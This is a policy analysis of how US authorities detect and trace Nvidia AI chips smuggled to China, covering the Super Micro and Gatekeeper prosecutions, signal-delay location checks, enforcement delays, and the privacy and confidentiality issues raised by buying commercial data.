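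Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027 and that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Quartz reported in May that all three men had pleaded not guilty, but Chang, whom prosecutors called a fugitive in March, had still not appeared in court by October.

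Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it moved to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

The case then grew to involve Megaspeed, which is not a defendant. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes as a Chinese electronics executive. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao conspired with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, including on behalf of Megaspeed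 and its customers.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 1,000, which would mean more than 8,000 chips at eight per server. Even if all of them were meant for Megaspeed, they would be only about a sixth of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's visits left unexplained. But the charges are a much more specific allegation of diversion than the gap in the customs records.

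In a related case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 who allegedly helped to forge documents to cover up server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. If the charges are true, comparing Nvidia's files with Super Micro's might not have exposed the false documents, because people at both companies helped to forge them.

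### What more data could have changed

Super Micro often shipped these servers first to its own facilities in Taiwan, so some of BIS's export filings may have named only Super Micro as the recipient. Customs records from the buyer's country might have shown the deliveries to the buyer. They would have been less useful for tracing the servers onward to China, because prosecutors say the conspirators concealed what they were shipping.

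Super Micro's order book was a better source, and BIS could have demanded it at any time. It would have shown one company buying an enormous number of servers. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the case, or about 10,000 servers. A server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts, so running all 10,000 would take about 100 megawatts before cooling, and few data centers in Southeast Asia are that large.

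The buyer would have had to show BIS a very big data center or explain why it was leaving billions of dollars' worth of hardware in storage. It might have answered with false documents, but an electricity company's records would have been harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that inspections can be useful even without a list of serial numbers if the building is plainly too small for the chips that should be in it.

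If such a comparison had led BIS to freeze shipments by mid-April 2025, the agency could have stopped at least the $510 million worth of servers that left over the following weeks, which is a fifth of the total, or about 16,000 chips at the average price. BIS would have needed sales figures from late 2024 or early 2025 and someone to review them, but not a data vendor.

More paperwork from the same people would have helped much less. A chain-of-custody check limited to documents might well have passed, because the false ones were written to agree with the rest. The sampling formula does not help either. Nearly every server was gone, so an inspector would need to turn on only one machine to find the problem, but could read the labels on 300 and find nothing. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them around.

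Company checks sometimes stop smugglers. In another case, prosecutors allege that three people used fake buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. Of those servers, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. Gerut reports that the purchase failed because of one company's compliance controls, and that a second order for 500 servers also failed. Those alleged smugglers were outsiders trying to deceive a seller, whereas a Super Micro co-founder was allegedly helping smugglers from inside the company.

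Investigators can also create their own location records. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). With a tracker, officials can follow the cargo during the weeks when they still have a chance to stop it. But they have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, so they still need a lead from another source.

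### Measuring location by signal delay

A running chip can provide evidence of its location. Advanced AI chips each contain a unique cryptographic key, which they can use to prove their identity without revealing it. To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took.

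Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Because the message has to go there and back, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in km ≈ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometers away. It therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

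A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is in China, since a busy network in Johor could also take 30 milliseconds to respond. The test can clear chips that are where they should be, and BIS would have to investigate any it doesn't clear. The test is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a reply would have to arrive within about 2 milliseconds to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side.

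This check would have been valuable in the Super Micro case because it doesn't depend on the seller's documents. A sales manager who puts the wrong customer on an invoice can't change how long a signal takes to reach Thailand. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argued that signal delay would be harder to falsify than GPS and, although much less precise, would be adequate for export controls. Developers have since built a rudimentary version that works on H100s.

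### Comparing the cost with inspections

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to locate chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes signal delay. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in October 2026 that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

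The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Every scenario depends on assumptions about costs and smuggling that the researchers chose, so the number of scenarios isn't evidence in itself. But a result that holds across all of them is at least unlikely to depend on one favorable assumption.

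The result also makes sense because an inspector has to travel to every new site, while one landmark server can check many chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the most expensive network would cost about $12.50 per chip per year, compared with a chip price that can reach $30,000.

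CSET rejected mail-in checks as insufficiently secure, but Avellar and Grunewald rate short-notice requests to mail in chips as highly effective. Nobody currently uses such requests to verify compliance with export controls, so neither judgment is based on experience with smuggled chips.

CSET still sees a role for physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. A signal-delay check can show that a chip isn't responding from Malaysia, but someone has to go to the data center to find out why. CSET also thinks location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

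### What signal-delay checks miss

Officials have their best chance to seize smuggled servers during the weeks when they sit in a warehouse or move between countries, but signal-delay checks don't work then because the chips are offline. The checks could still reveal a problem soon afterwards if the rules gave buyers a deadline for bringing chips online. In the Super Micro case, tens of thousands of chips due to come online in Southeast Asia would not have done so. The buyer might have said that they were still in storage, but BIS could then have asked it to connect a few.

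Chips without the necessary software won't respond to location checks either. Nvidia could install it on new chips and offer an update for older ones, but smugglers have no reason to install the update. The checks would therefore miss most of the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China. Honest buyers may also run data centers deliberately cut off from the internet, so BIS would have to check those some other way.

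Avellar and Grunewald warn that a determined adversary could also interfere with the measurement by manipulating network routes or compromising landmark servers, and they suggest dense networks of servers near high-risk countries. Tee and Happel write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and their prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would presumably be much harder than forging an invoice, so even an imperfect check would make smuggling harder.

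Location data also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that location data would require too much infrastructure and international cooperation to be useful. That seems too pessimistic about smuggling, where the main question is whether the chip is still in Singapore. The objection is fair when a Chinese company rents the chip over the internet, because BIS then needs the data center's customer files to identify the user.

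### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has told reporters that it has no visibility into diversion once hardware leaves authorized channels. However, Avellar and Grunewald report that the company has confirmed it is developing software that checks a chip's location using communication delays with Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. Customers would choose whether to use the software, which greatly limits its value for enforcement because smugglers will opt out. Still, if most honest customers opted in, investigators would have fewer customers to look into.

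The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would have the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that Nvidia agrees it can do the checks in software. The group also quotes Nvidia as arguing that commercial chip sales threaten national security no more than sales of airliners or pickup trucks do.

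The bill doesn't prescribe a single technology, so companies could, for example, use periodic on-site audits for offline data centers. According to the CAIS Action Fund, companies would keep the location data themselves and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. How quickly BIS learned of a missing chip would therefore depend on how often the company checked and how soon it decided the evidence was credible. Super Micro's compliance staff had suspicions, so it would also matter a great deal whether the people receiving the data could report it without a sales executive's approval.

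The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law by the end of October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

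## How long tracing takes

Chip diversion cases often become public years after the first chips left, which makes enforcement look slower than it is. Officials may have detained goods or warned a seller long before prosecutors announced anything. The time to action has five stages:

1. Someone creates a record, such as an export filing or an invoice.
2. The record becomes available to an investigator.
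3. Someone notices that it looks wrong.
4. Officials confirm that chips have been diverted or soon will be.
5. Officials detain the goods, put the companies on the Entity List or bring charges.

Buying data mainly shortens the wait for records. It can also help someone notice a problem, if BIS has the software and analysts to use the data.

### How old the records are

| Record | Delay before BIS can read it |
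|---|---|
| License application | None; it arrives before the chips ship |
| Export filing | None, but it covers only goods leaving the United States |
| Seller's orders and serial numbers | They exist from the day of the sale, but BIS has to ask |
| Malaysian and Indonesian shipment records | Apparently a few weeks |
| Malaysian monthly trade totals | About 20 to 50 days |
| Bank's suspicious activity report | Up to 30 days after the bank detects a problem, or 60 if it has no suspect |
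| Chinese procurement notice | Three weeks or less in one recent case |
| Inventory report from an approved data center | Up to six months |
| Teardown of a new Chinese processor | Five to eight months after mass production began for Huawei's 910C; about two years after release for the 910B |
| Company accounts | More than ten months after the end of the year, in Megaspeed's case |

Most of these delays are under two months, while the known cases ran much longer. The rest of the time must have gone to noticing, confirming and acting, unless BIS never received the relevant record.

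### Seven cases by date

The table counts months from the start of the alleged diversion, or from the order in the case where nothing shipped. It gives a range where prosecutors or officials named only a year.

| Case | Start | First known official step | Public charge | First alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | October 2022 | Office search just before the charge (33 months) | August 2025 (33 months) | Not published |
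| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston purchases | November 2024 | BIS detained goods in February 2025 (3 months) | December 2025 (12 months) | Not published |
| Earthmade Computer, California | 2023 | Arrest in October 2026 (33 to 45 months) | October 2026 (33 to 45 months) | Not published |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | October 2024 | Officials stopped two later attempts, on unpublished dates | November 2025 (13 months) | Not published |
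| Failed order through Thailand | October 2023 | Phone search in February 2026 (28 months) | March 2026 (29 months) | Anonymous tip |
| Super Micro | 2024 | BIS freeze, probably in August 2025 (8 to 20 months) | March 2026 (15 to 27 months) | Not published |
| Sophgo | 2023 | Order to TSMC in November 2024 (10 to 22 months) | None | Private teardown |

The failed order through Thailand shows how a charge date can mislead about how long tracing takes. BIS received an anonymous email about the buyers in early 2024, with screenshots of their messages, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The seller, probably Super Micro, was already suspicious and told the buyers it was "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai customer was copied on the emails, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The chip designer had doubts too, so the seller put the order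 on hold and refunded the partial payment. Border officers searched one man's phone two years later, and the arrests followed within six weeks. The charge came 29 months after the order, but no chips from that order reached China.

In the Florida case, the defendants allegedly used a fake real-estate company to send 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Gerut reports that law enforcement disrupted two other attempts, involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200s. So officials also acted before the indictment in this case, though the public record doesn't show how long before.

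### Operation Gatekeeper, day by day

Gatekeeper has the most detailed public timeline. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman, used a shell company to buy Nvidia chips from Lenovo for Chinese customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* values the exports and attempted exports at at least $160 million. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty by early 2026, when The Wire China described the case.

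The first batch was 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each. Hsu told Lenovo that they were for an American user. The boards left for Singapore on November 25, 2024, and went on to Hong Kong, according to Covering Katy, a Texas news site. On February 24, 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped the next batch in Atlanta. CyberScoop reports that its paperwork was incorrect, but nobody has said why the agents checked the shipment.

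Stopping a smuggler's second shipment after 91 days is quick by the standards of these cases, but it didn't end the smuggling. On March 14, 18 days later, Hsu's company arranged to collect more chips from the same supplier, according to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Gong. BIS may not have warned Lenovo about Hsu, or agents may have let the sale go ahead to see where the chips went. Either way, BIS already had the name of Hsu's company and didn't need a data vendor to find it. Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork and that it has cooperated fully with the authorities.

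The chips now went to warehouses around New York, where Gong's workers allegedly covered the Nvidia labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. On March 12 a New York shipping company began declaring "adapters" for export to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. In its export filings, the company stated that no license was required and left the classification field blank, which O'Neill describes as a known way to conceal goods. It listed a Colorado company as the American party behind the exports. When agents eventually visited the Colorado company's address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

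| Stage | Date in 2025 | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First false filing enters the government's system | March 12 | |
| Agents learn of chips at a New Jersey warehouse | May 10 | 59 |
| Undercover agent sees workers changing labels | May 12 | 2 |
| BIS detains the goods | May 13 | 1 |
| Prosecutors announce the case | December 8 | 209 |

There was no record delay, and agents took three days to confirm the suspicion and seize more than $30 million worth of goods. As far as the complaint shows, nobody connected the filings with smuggling for nearly all the time before the seizure. Agents were already investigating the network, but they seem to have found the warehouse through a person. The Wire China says it isn't clear who tipped them off. The complaint describes a May 10 interview in which a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told agents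 about 14 pallets stored there and 26 more on the way.

A commercial company database might have helped during those 59 days by showing that the Colorado firm did no evident business. A program comparing new exporters with such a database could have flagged the firm in March, but it would also have flagged many honest startups in co-working spaces.

Investigators gathered more evidence in the seven months between the seizure and the announcement. The smugglers thought that someone had stolen the chips and offered an undercover agent $1 million to return them. Yuan allegedly helped to organize the team that inspected the goods before the payment. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the BIS statement against Yuan, dates his part in the conspiracy from about May 21, eight days after the seizure. Prosecutors would have had no case against him if they had charged everyone in mid-May.

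Gatekeeper's starting date is also debatable. According to the complaints, the wider conspiracy, centered on a Hong Kong logistics company, began in November 2023. If that is the starting date, the first official step came 15 months later instead of three.

### The two slower California cases

The ALX Solutions case looks much worse. Two people in the Los Angeles area founded the company 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it would sell, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Prosecutors allege that it sent chips to China without licenses from October 2022 to July 2025. It made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia by December 2024, about one every five or six weeks.

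American records contained many warning signs. The buyers named on the shipments never paid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, with one payment of $1 million in January 2024. Export filings alone would have shown a young company repeatedly selling to freight forwarders, which move other people's goods and rarely need AI chips. An investigator would have had to compare the filings with bank records to discover who was really paying.

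ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, but the published accounts don't say when. If the check took place in 2023, BIS let a known problem run for two years, but if it took place in early 2025, the agency was slow to notice the problem and then acted fairly quickly. At the end of the investigation, both defendants were in custody about a week after officers searched the office and seized their phones.

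In the newest case, Earthmade Computer's owner, Greg Lui, was arrested on October 1, 2026, after an FBI investigation, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). The alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came at least 21 months after it ended. Something may have interrupted the business earlier, but no interruption appears in the public accounts.

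In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers worth $7.6 million, which went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list that named the controlled chips. In March an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). The email suggests that the official had asked where the servers were.

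A Malaysian government official apparently had an emailed admission within three months of the order, about two and a half years before the arrest. Nobody has said whether Malaysia passed the email to the United States, or when American investigators first read it. Malaysia didn't yet require permits for re-exporting these chips, so the official may have had no reason to treat the email as evidence of an offense.

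*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) also reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. If the money arrived evenly, about $120 million came after March. A prompt call from Malaysian officials to U.S. officials could have helped more than any database.

### What started the investigations

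*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for putting location-checking radios inside chip packages, says investigators reconstructed the ALX and Earthmade diversions from shipping and payment records "years or months later." That seems to describe correctly how investigators proved the cases, but neither the paper's description nor the public accounts show what first made them suspicious.

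Tips and a teardown are the only clearly documented starting points in the table. Morrison Foerster says enforcement actions can also begin with end-use checks and cargo detentions at ports. No public account of the seven cases credits purchased trade data, but this is only weak evidence that such data didn't help. BIS prefers not to reveal what it buys, and O'Neill says his statement includes only enough facts to establish probable cause.

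The cases are also a skewed sample. The ALX, Gatekeeper and Earthmade cases all involved chips sent from the United States, where BIS has export filings and prosecutors can arrest people. Purchased customs data would be most useful against networks that operate entirely abroad, but those are much less likely to reach an American court. The cases can therefore show that BIS is sometimes slow with records it already has, but they provide no estimate of how much time foreign records would save.

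### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a network moves 1,000 chips a month into China and stops permanently when officials act. If officials take 18 months, it moves 18,000 chips. Acting after six months would limit the total to 6,000, keeping 12,000 chips out of China.

The Atlanta seizure didn't permanently stop Gatekeeper's network. The benefit of acting earlier depends on how long a network needs to rebuild and whether officials have to start over when it does. The table follows the invented network for three years, assuming that officials take as long to stop each new version as they did the last.

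| Time to rebuild | Chips moved if officials need 18 months | Chips moved if they need 6 | Chips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rebuilds | 18,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 12 months | 24,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 month | 35,000 | 31,000 | 4,000 |

When a network can rebuild in a month, cutting the time to action by two-thirds reduces the number of chips moved by only 11 percent. Officials would do better to make rebuilding harder, for example by arresting the organizers or getting suppliers to refuse their orders. The 11 percent figure assumes that investigators take as long to find the rebuilt network as they took to find the original. That is somewhat harsh, because they should find the same people faster the second time, as they did in Gatekeeper, where a second seizure came 78 days after the first.

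The figures also leave out deterrence. Someone who expects to be caught after six months may never start smuggling, and if enough people are deterred this way, faster enforcement could prevent far more diversion than the table shows. There is no good estimate of how many people would be deterred.

### How many alarms BIS could follow up

More data also produces more suspects, most of whom may be innocent. Take an invented year with 10,000 sales of AI servers, of which 1 percent, or 100, end in diversion. A computer screen catches 80 percent of the diversions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest sales:

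- True alarms: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Share of alarms that are true: 80 ÷ 575 ≈ 14 percent

The screen looks accurate, but six out of seven alarms are false because honest sales are so much more common.

Visiting the buyer in all 575 flagged sales would take up 31 percent of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025. This is a heavy but plausible load, since a pair of agents that can complete 25 to 30 checks a week could finish in about five months. Checking the buyers before shipment would be a bigger change, because BIS made only 54 pre-shipment checks that year. The 80 real cases would then need investigators and lawyers for much longer than a visit takes.

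A second screen would leave fewer alarms to investigate. If BIS ran the flagged sales through an ownership check with the same error rates, 64 true alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so nearly three-quarters would be real. But the two screens together would miss 36 diversions instead of 20. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Both screens might flag an honest new company in a shared office, in which case the second would remove fewer false alarms.

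The share of alarms that are false also depends on which sales BIS screens. Perhaps 10 percent of sales to newly founded companies in a common transit country would be diversions, so applying the same screen to 10,000 of those sales would give 800 true alarms and 450 false ones. BIS could then check the largest orders first. Two companies account for most of the chips in the known cases, so this should catch a large share of the diverted chips with relatively few visits.

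### What data can speed up

Purchased customs records would mainly speed up the second stage, and only for shipments between foreign countries. For goods that leave from California or New York, a vendor can add only context about the companies named in the export filing.

Confirming a suspicion often depends on other governments. According to Fortune (2025), Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, didn't know for certain whether the servers in a 2025 fraud case had stayed in Malaysia, and Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States. A customs database might have given Singapore a lead, but only Malaysian officers could inspect a warehouse there.

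Staff shortages slow both confirmation and action. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop, and that current ones probably won't produce indictments or civil actions for several more years. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for 1,077 positions in 2027, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. But new employees need training, and The Wire China reports that BIS has steadily lost experienced ones since the start of 2025. The larger budget may take a year or two to speed up cases.

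Some delays are political. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and put it on the Entity List about two years later, in November 2026. Part of that time went to gathering evidence, but a listing also affects relations with Singapore and China and the sales of a very large American company. Politicians can also change what counts as diversion. Many of the chips smuggled in the Gatekeeper case were H200s, and on the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

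### Which deadlines officials can meet

Officials have sometimes stopped chips before they left for China. BIS did so in Atlanta and New Jersey, and in June 2026 Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers described in the paperwork as ordinary computer components, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). In the New Jersey and Malaysian cases, someone physically inspected the goods. Customs records that are several weeks old will rarely let officials inspect a shipment before it leaves. Earthmade's 27 servers went from an order in California to a buyer in China in three months at most, and they would have spent only part of that time in Malaysia.

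Commercial data is much more likely to help officials stop a network's later shipments. If ALX's 21 known shipments were evenly spaced, a trace that took a year would still have finished before about half of them. Even the slowest customs records in the table would have been fast enough for that if someone had read them.

Finding chips before they lose their value is easier still, because older chips have stayed valuable in China. The Florida defendants were allegedly still smuggling the A100, a 2020 model, in January 2025, and O'Neill lists A100 boards among the goods at the New Jersey warehouse that May. Hsu paid Lenovo about $22,500 per H100 in October 2024 and agreed in January 2025 to pay about $23,200 per chip for a mix of H100s and H200s. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,500 each for two H200s. That price suggests that the H200, a two-year-old design,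 hadn't become cheap. It doesn't show that prices have nearly tripled, because this was a tiny order from a reseller and a blacklisted buyer probably pays extra.

Newer chips will probably push down the prices of older ones eventually. Nvidia's B200 came out roughly two years after the H100 and is 2.5 times as fast. If the H100's price tracked its speed relative to Nvidia's newest chip, it would fall about 37 percent a year. After 33 months, the time the ALX case took, the H100 would still be worth 28 percent of its original price. Actual prices seem to have fallen more slowly.

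Because the chips are durable, an investigator who traces one after three years may still find it in use. But their durability also makes delay more harmful. A chip that reaches China because officials acted too late will be useful there for years, and a prosecution in California won't recover it.

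## Privacy, confidentiality and cost

Faster tracing would require BIS to collect more records about companies and people, most of whom have never diverted anything. Privacy advocates object to agencies buying information that would otherwise require a court order. Exporters worry about who will see their customer lists. Spending on data would also leave BIS with less money for agents.

### Buying records instead of asking a judge

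The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires officials to get a warrant before they search someone's property or papers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this protection doesn't cover a suspect's bank records, because the suspect had already given the information to the bank. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, applies to most business records.

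The court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone companies, using a court order that was easier to get than a warrant. Five of the nine justices held that the investigators had needed a warrant because the records gave a detailed account of his movements. The majority said its decision was narrow and did not cover conventional business records.

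The phone companies in *Carpenter* had to hand over the records, so the court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant when a company offers similar records for sale. Some agencies have concluded that they don't need one. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data.

A gap in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes such purchases easier. The act generally stops phone, email and cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give many of the same records to private buyers. A data broker can buy the records and resell them to an agency. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed this gap by requiring a court order for the records. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

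The privacy objection is strong for phone locations but much weaker for most of the records that would help trace AI chips. BIS can already demand an American seller's files with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's prior approval, so buying them would bypass few legal safeguards. No American court could order Malaysian customs to hand over its import records, so buying those doesn't bypass an American safeguard. Foreign companies with no presence in the United States also usually can't invoke the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from a search by American agents.

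Buying data can still bypass the rules of the country it came from. Whoever leaked the Russian customs records probably broke Russian law, but few people in Washington are likely to have objected. A similar leak from Malaysia would be more awkward, because BIS needs Malaysian officers to inspect warehouses.

### Companies, directors and cloud users

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has written the most detailed federal rules on purchased data. Its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) offers a useful test of which records deserve extra protection, although it does not bind BIS, which is not an intelligence agency.

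Under the framework, purchased data is "sensitive" if an agency expects it to contain a substantial volume of information that identifies Americans. A much smaller volume is enough if the data covers matters such as their health, finances or religion, or reveals a "pattern of life" by showing their activities over time. Public filings and records are exempt, even if the agency pays for a subscription to read them.

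| Record | Whom it describes | Sensitive under the ODNI test? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian import records | Mostly foreign companies | Probably not |
| Company registries | Directors and shareholders | No, because they are public filings |
| A broker's data on how people use cloud services | Individual users | Yes, if it covers more than a few Americans |

Before buying sensitive data, an agency must establish a need for it, confirm its legal authority, weigh the privacy risks and consider filtering out or masking personal details. The agency's head or a senior delegate must approve the purchase. But the agencies apply these rules themselves, and Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* says the rules cover information that the agencies "deem" sensitive. ODNI's *Policies* page still lists the framework but says that intelligence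 policies are under review, so the rules may change.

The exemption for public filings seems too broad. A registry entry naming a director in Penang reveals little about her by itself, but a vendor can combine it with her home address, her relatives' companies and every shipment she has signed for. The result is closer to a personal dossier, even if each piece comes from a public record. Customs brokers are particularly exposed, because a broker who files declarations for 300 importers will eventually appear next to a smuggler in the data, just as a company-secretary firm will share its address with one.

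These people also have the least legal protection. The Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people see and correct many of the files that federal agencies keep on them, originally covered only US citizens and permanent residents and was later extended to citizens of some allied countries. A Malaysian broker whom BIS wrongly links to a smuggler may never learn of the error and couldn't use the act to correct it.

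Cloud records raise the most serious privacy problem. A usage log can show what a researcher was working on, when and from where, which makes it much more like the phone records in *Carpenter* than a bill of lading. BIS rarely needs that much detail. To enforce its November 2026 rule on remote access, it mainly needs to know which company is renting the chips, who owns that company and how much computing power it uses. BIS could ask data centers for that information and get a warrant for the rest, so it has no good reason to buy usage logs from a broker.

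### What BIS has to keep secret

Companies care about secrecy because a list of customers, quantities and prices is valuable to competitors. If AMD could read Nvidia's export filings, it would know which customers to approach and roughly how much to charge.

Two federal laws protect the confidentiality of export information. The first, 13 U.S.C. 301(g), exempts export filings from public disclosure unless the secretary of commerce decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), requires BIS to withhold from the public much of what it learns from companies, including license applications, reports required by the regulations and evidence from investigations, unless the secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. BIS can't use the second law to withhold this information from Congress.

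Both laws let BIS use the information to trace chips but limit whom BIS can show it to, so a purchased record can be useful even when BIS already knows what it contains. Suppose one server builder's export filings show that a company in Penang has received 200 servers, and a rival is about to sell the same company 200 more. BIS can't simply forward the filings to the rival. But if a Malaysian import record shows the same deliveries, the rival could buy that record itself, and BIS can refer to it as long as the vendor's contract allows. BIS's supplier list letters on Russia relied on "commercially available datasets" in this way.

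The same laws complicate cooperation with other governments. To compare American and Malaysian records effectively, BIS would have to give Malaysian customs a list of licensed shipments. This would probably not count as public disclosure, but American exporters would want to know who in Malaysia could read the list. The two governments would need an agreement on that, which could also limit the list to recipients, quantities and serial numbers, leaving out prices.

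A leak or theft is probably a bigger risk than official disclosure. Since November 2026, BIS has been collecting applications and reports on nearly every lawful sale of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, and adding them to systems that date from 2006. A Chinese intelligence service would want to read those files because they show which suppliers BIS has approved and what it has asked them.

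BIS can reduce this risk by collecting less data. One method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the names that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. BIS could use it to compare its suspects with a distributor's customers. However, the basic version finds only exact matches, so "Bluefern Cloud Inc." would not match "Bluefern Cloud Incorporated". It would work much better with registration numbers, which sellers could collect from every customer.

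### Would demanding records make companies less helpful?

BIS relies on companies to report their own violations and pass on suspicions about customers, and officials fear that demanding more from them would discourage this. After the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked four chipmakers for records in September 2023, BIS told the staff that the request might make the companies less willing to cooperate voluntarily. Its concern was limited to information about its own dealings with the companies. The staff refused to narrow the request, and their report gives no sign that cooperation suffered.

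For self-reporting, the effect could well go the other way. BIS's penalty guidelines roughly halve the starting point for a fine if a company discloses a violation itself. Suppose a company has committed a violation that would cost it $10 million if BIS found out, or $5 million if it confessed, and that it cares only about the expected fine:

| Chance that BIS finds the violation | Expected fine if the company stays silent | Fine if it confesses | Cheaper choice |
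|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | $5 million | Silence |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million | Either |
| 60% | $6 million | $5 million | Confession |

Confessing saves a company money only if BIS has a better than even chance of finding the violation on its own. Better data raises that chance, so it should lead more companies to confess. This calculation leaves out reputation, legal fees and the risk that an executive goes to prison, which could make a company more or less likely to confess.

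Informal tips are easier to discourage. A sales manager who has doubts about a customer may not call BIS if it could use the call to show that the company knew about a red flag. BIS could promise not to use a prompt, honest tip against the company that gave it. But BIS's own conduct may affect tips more than any demand for records. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), by Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that advises exporters, cites reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. Companies that can't get an answer from BIS have less reason to volunteer information to it.

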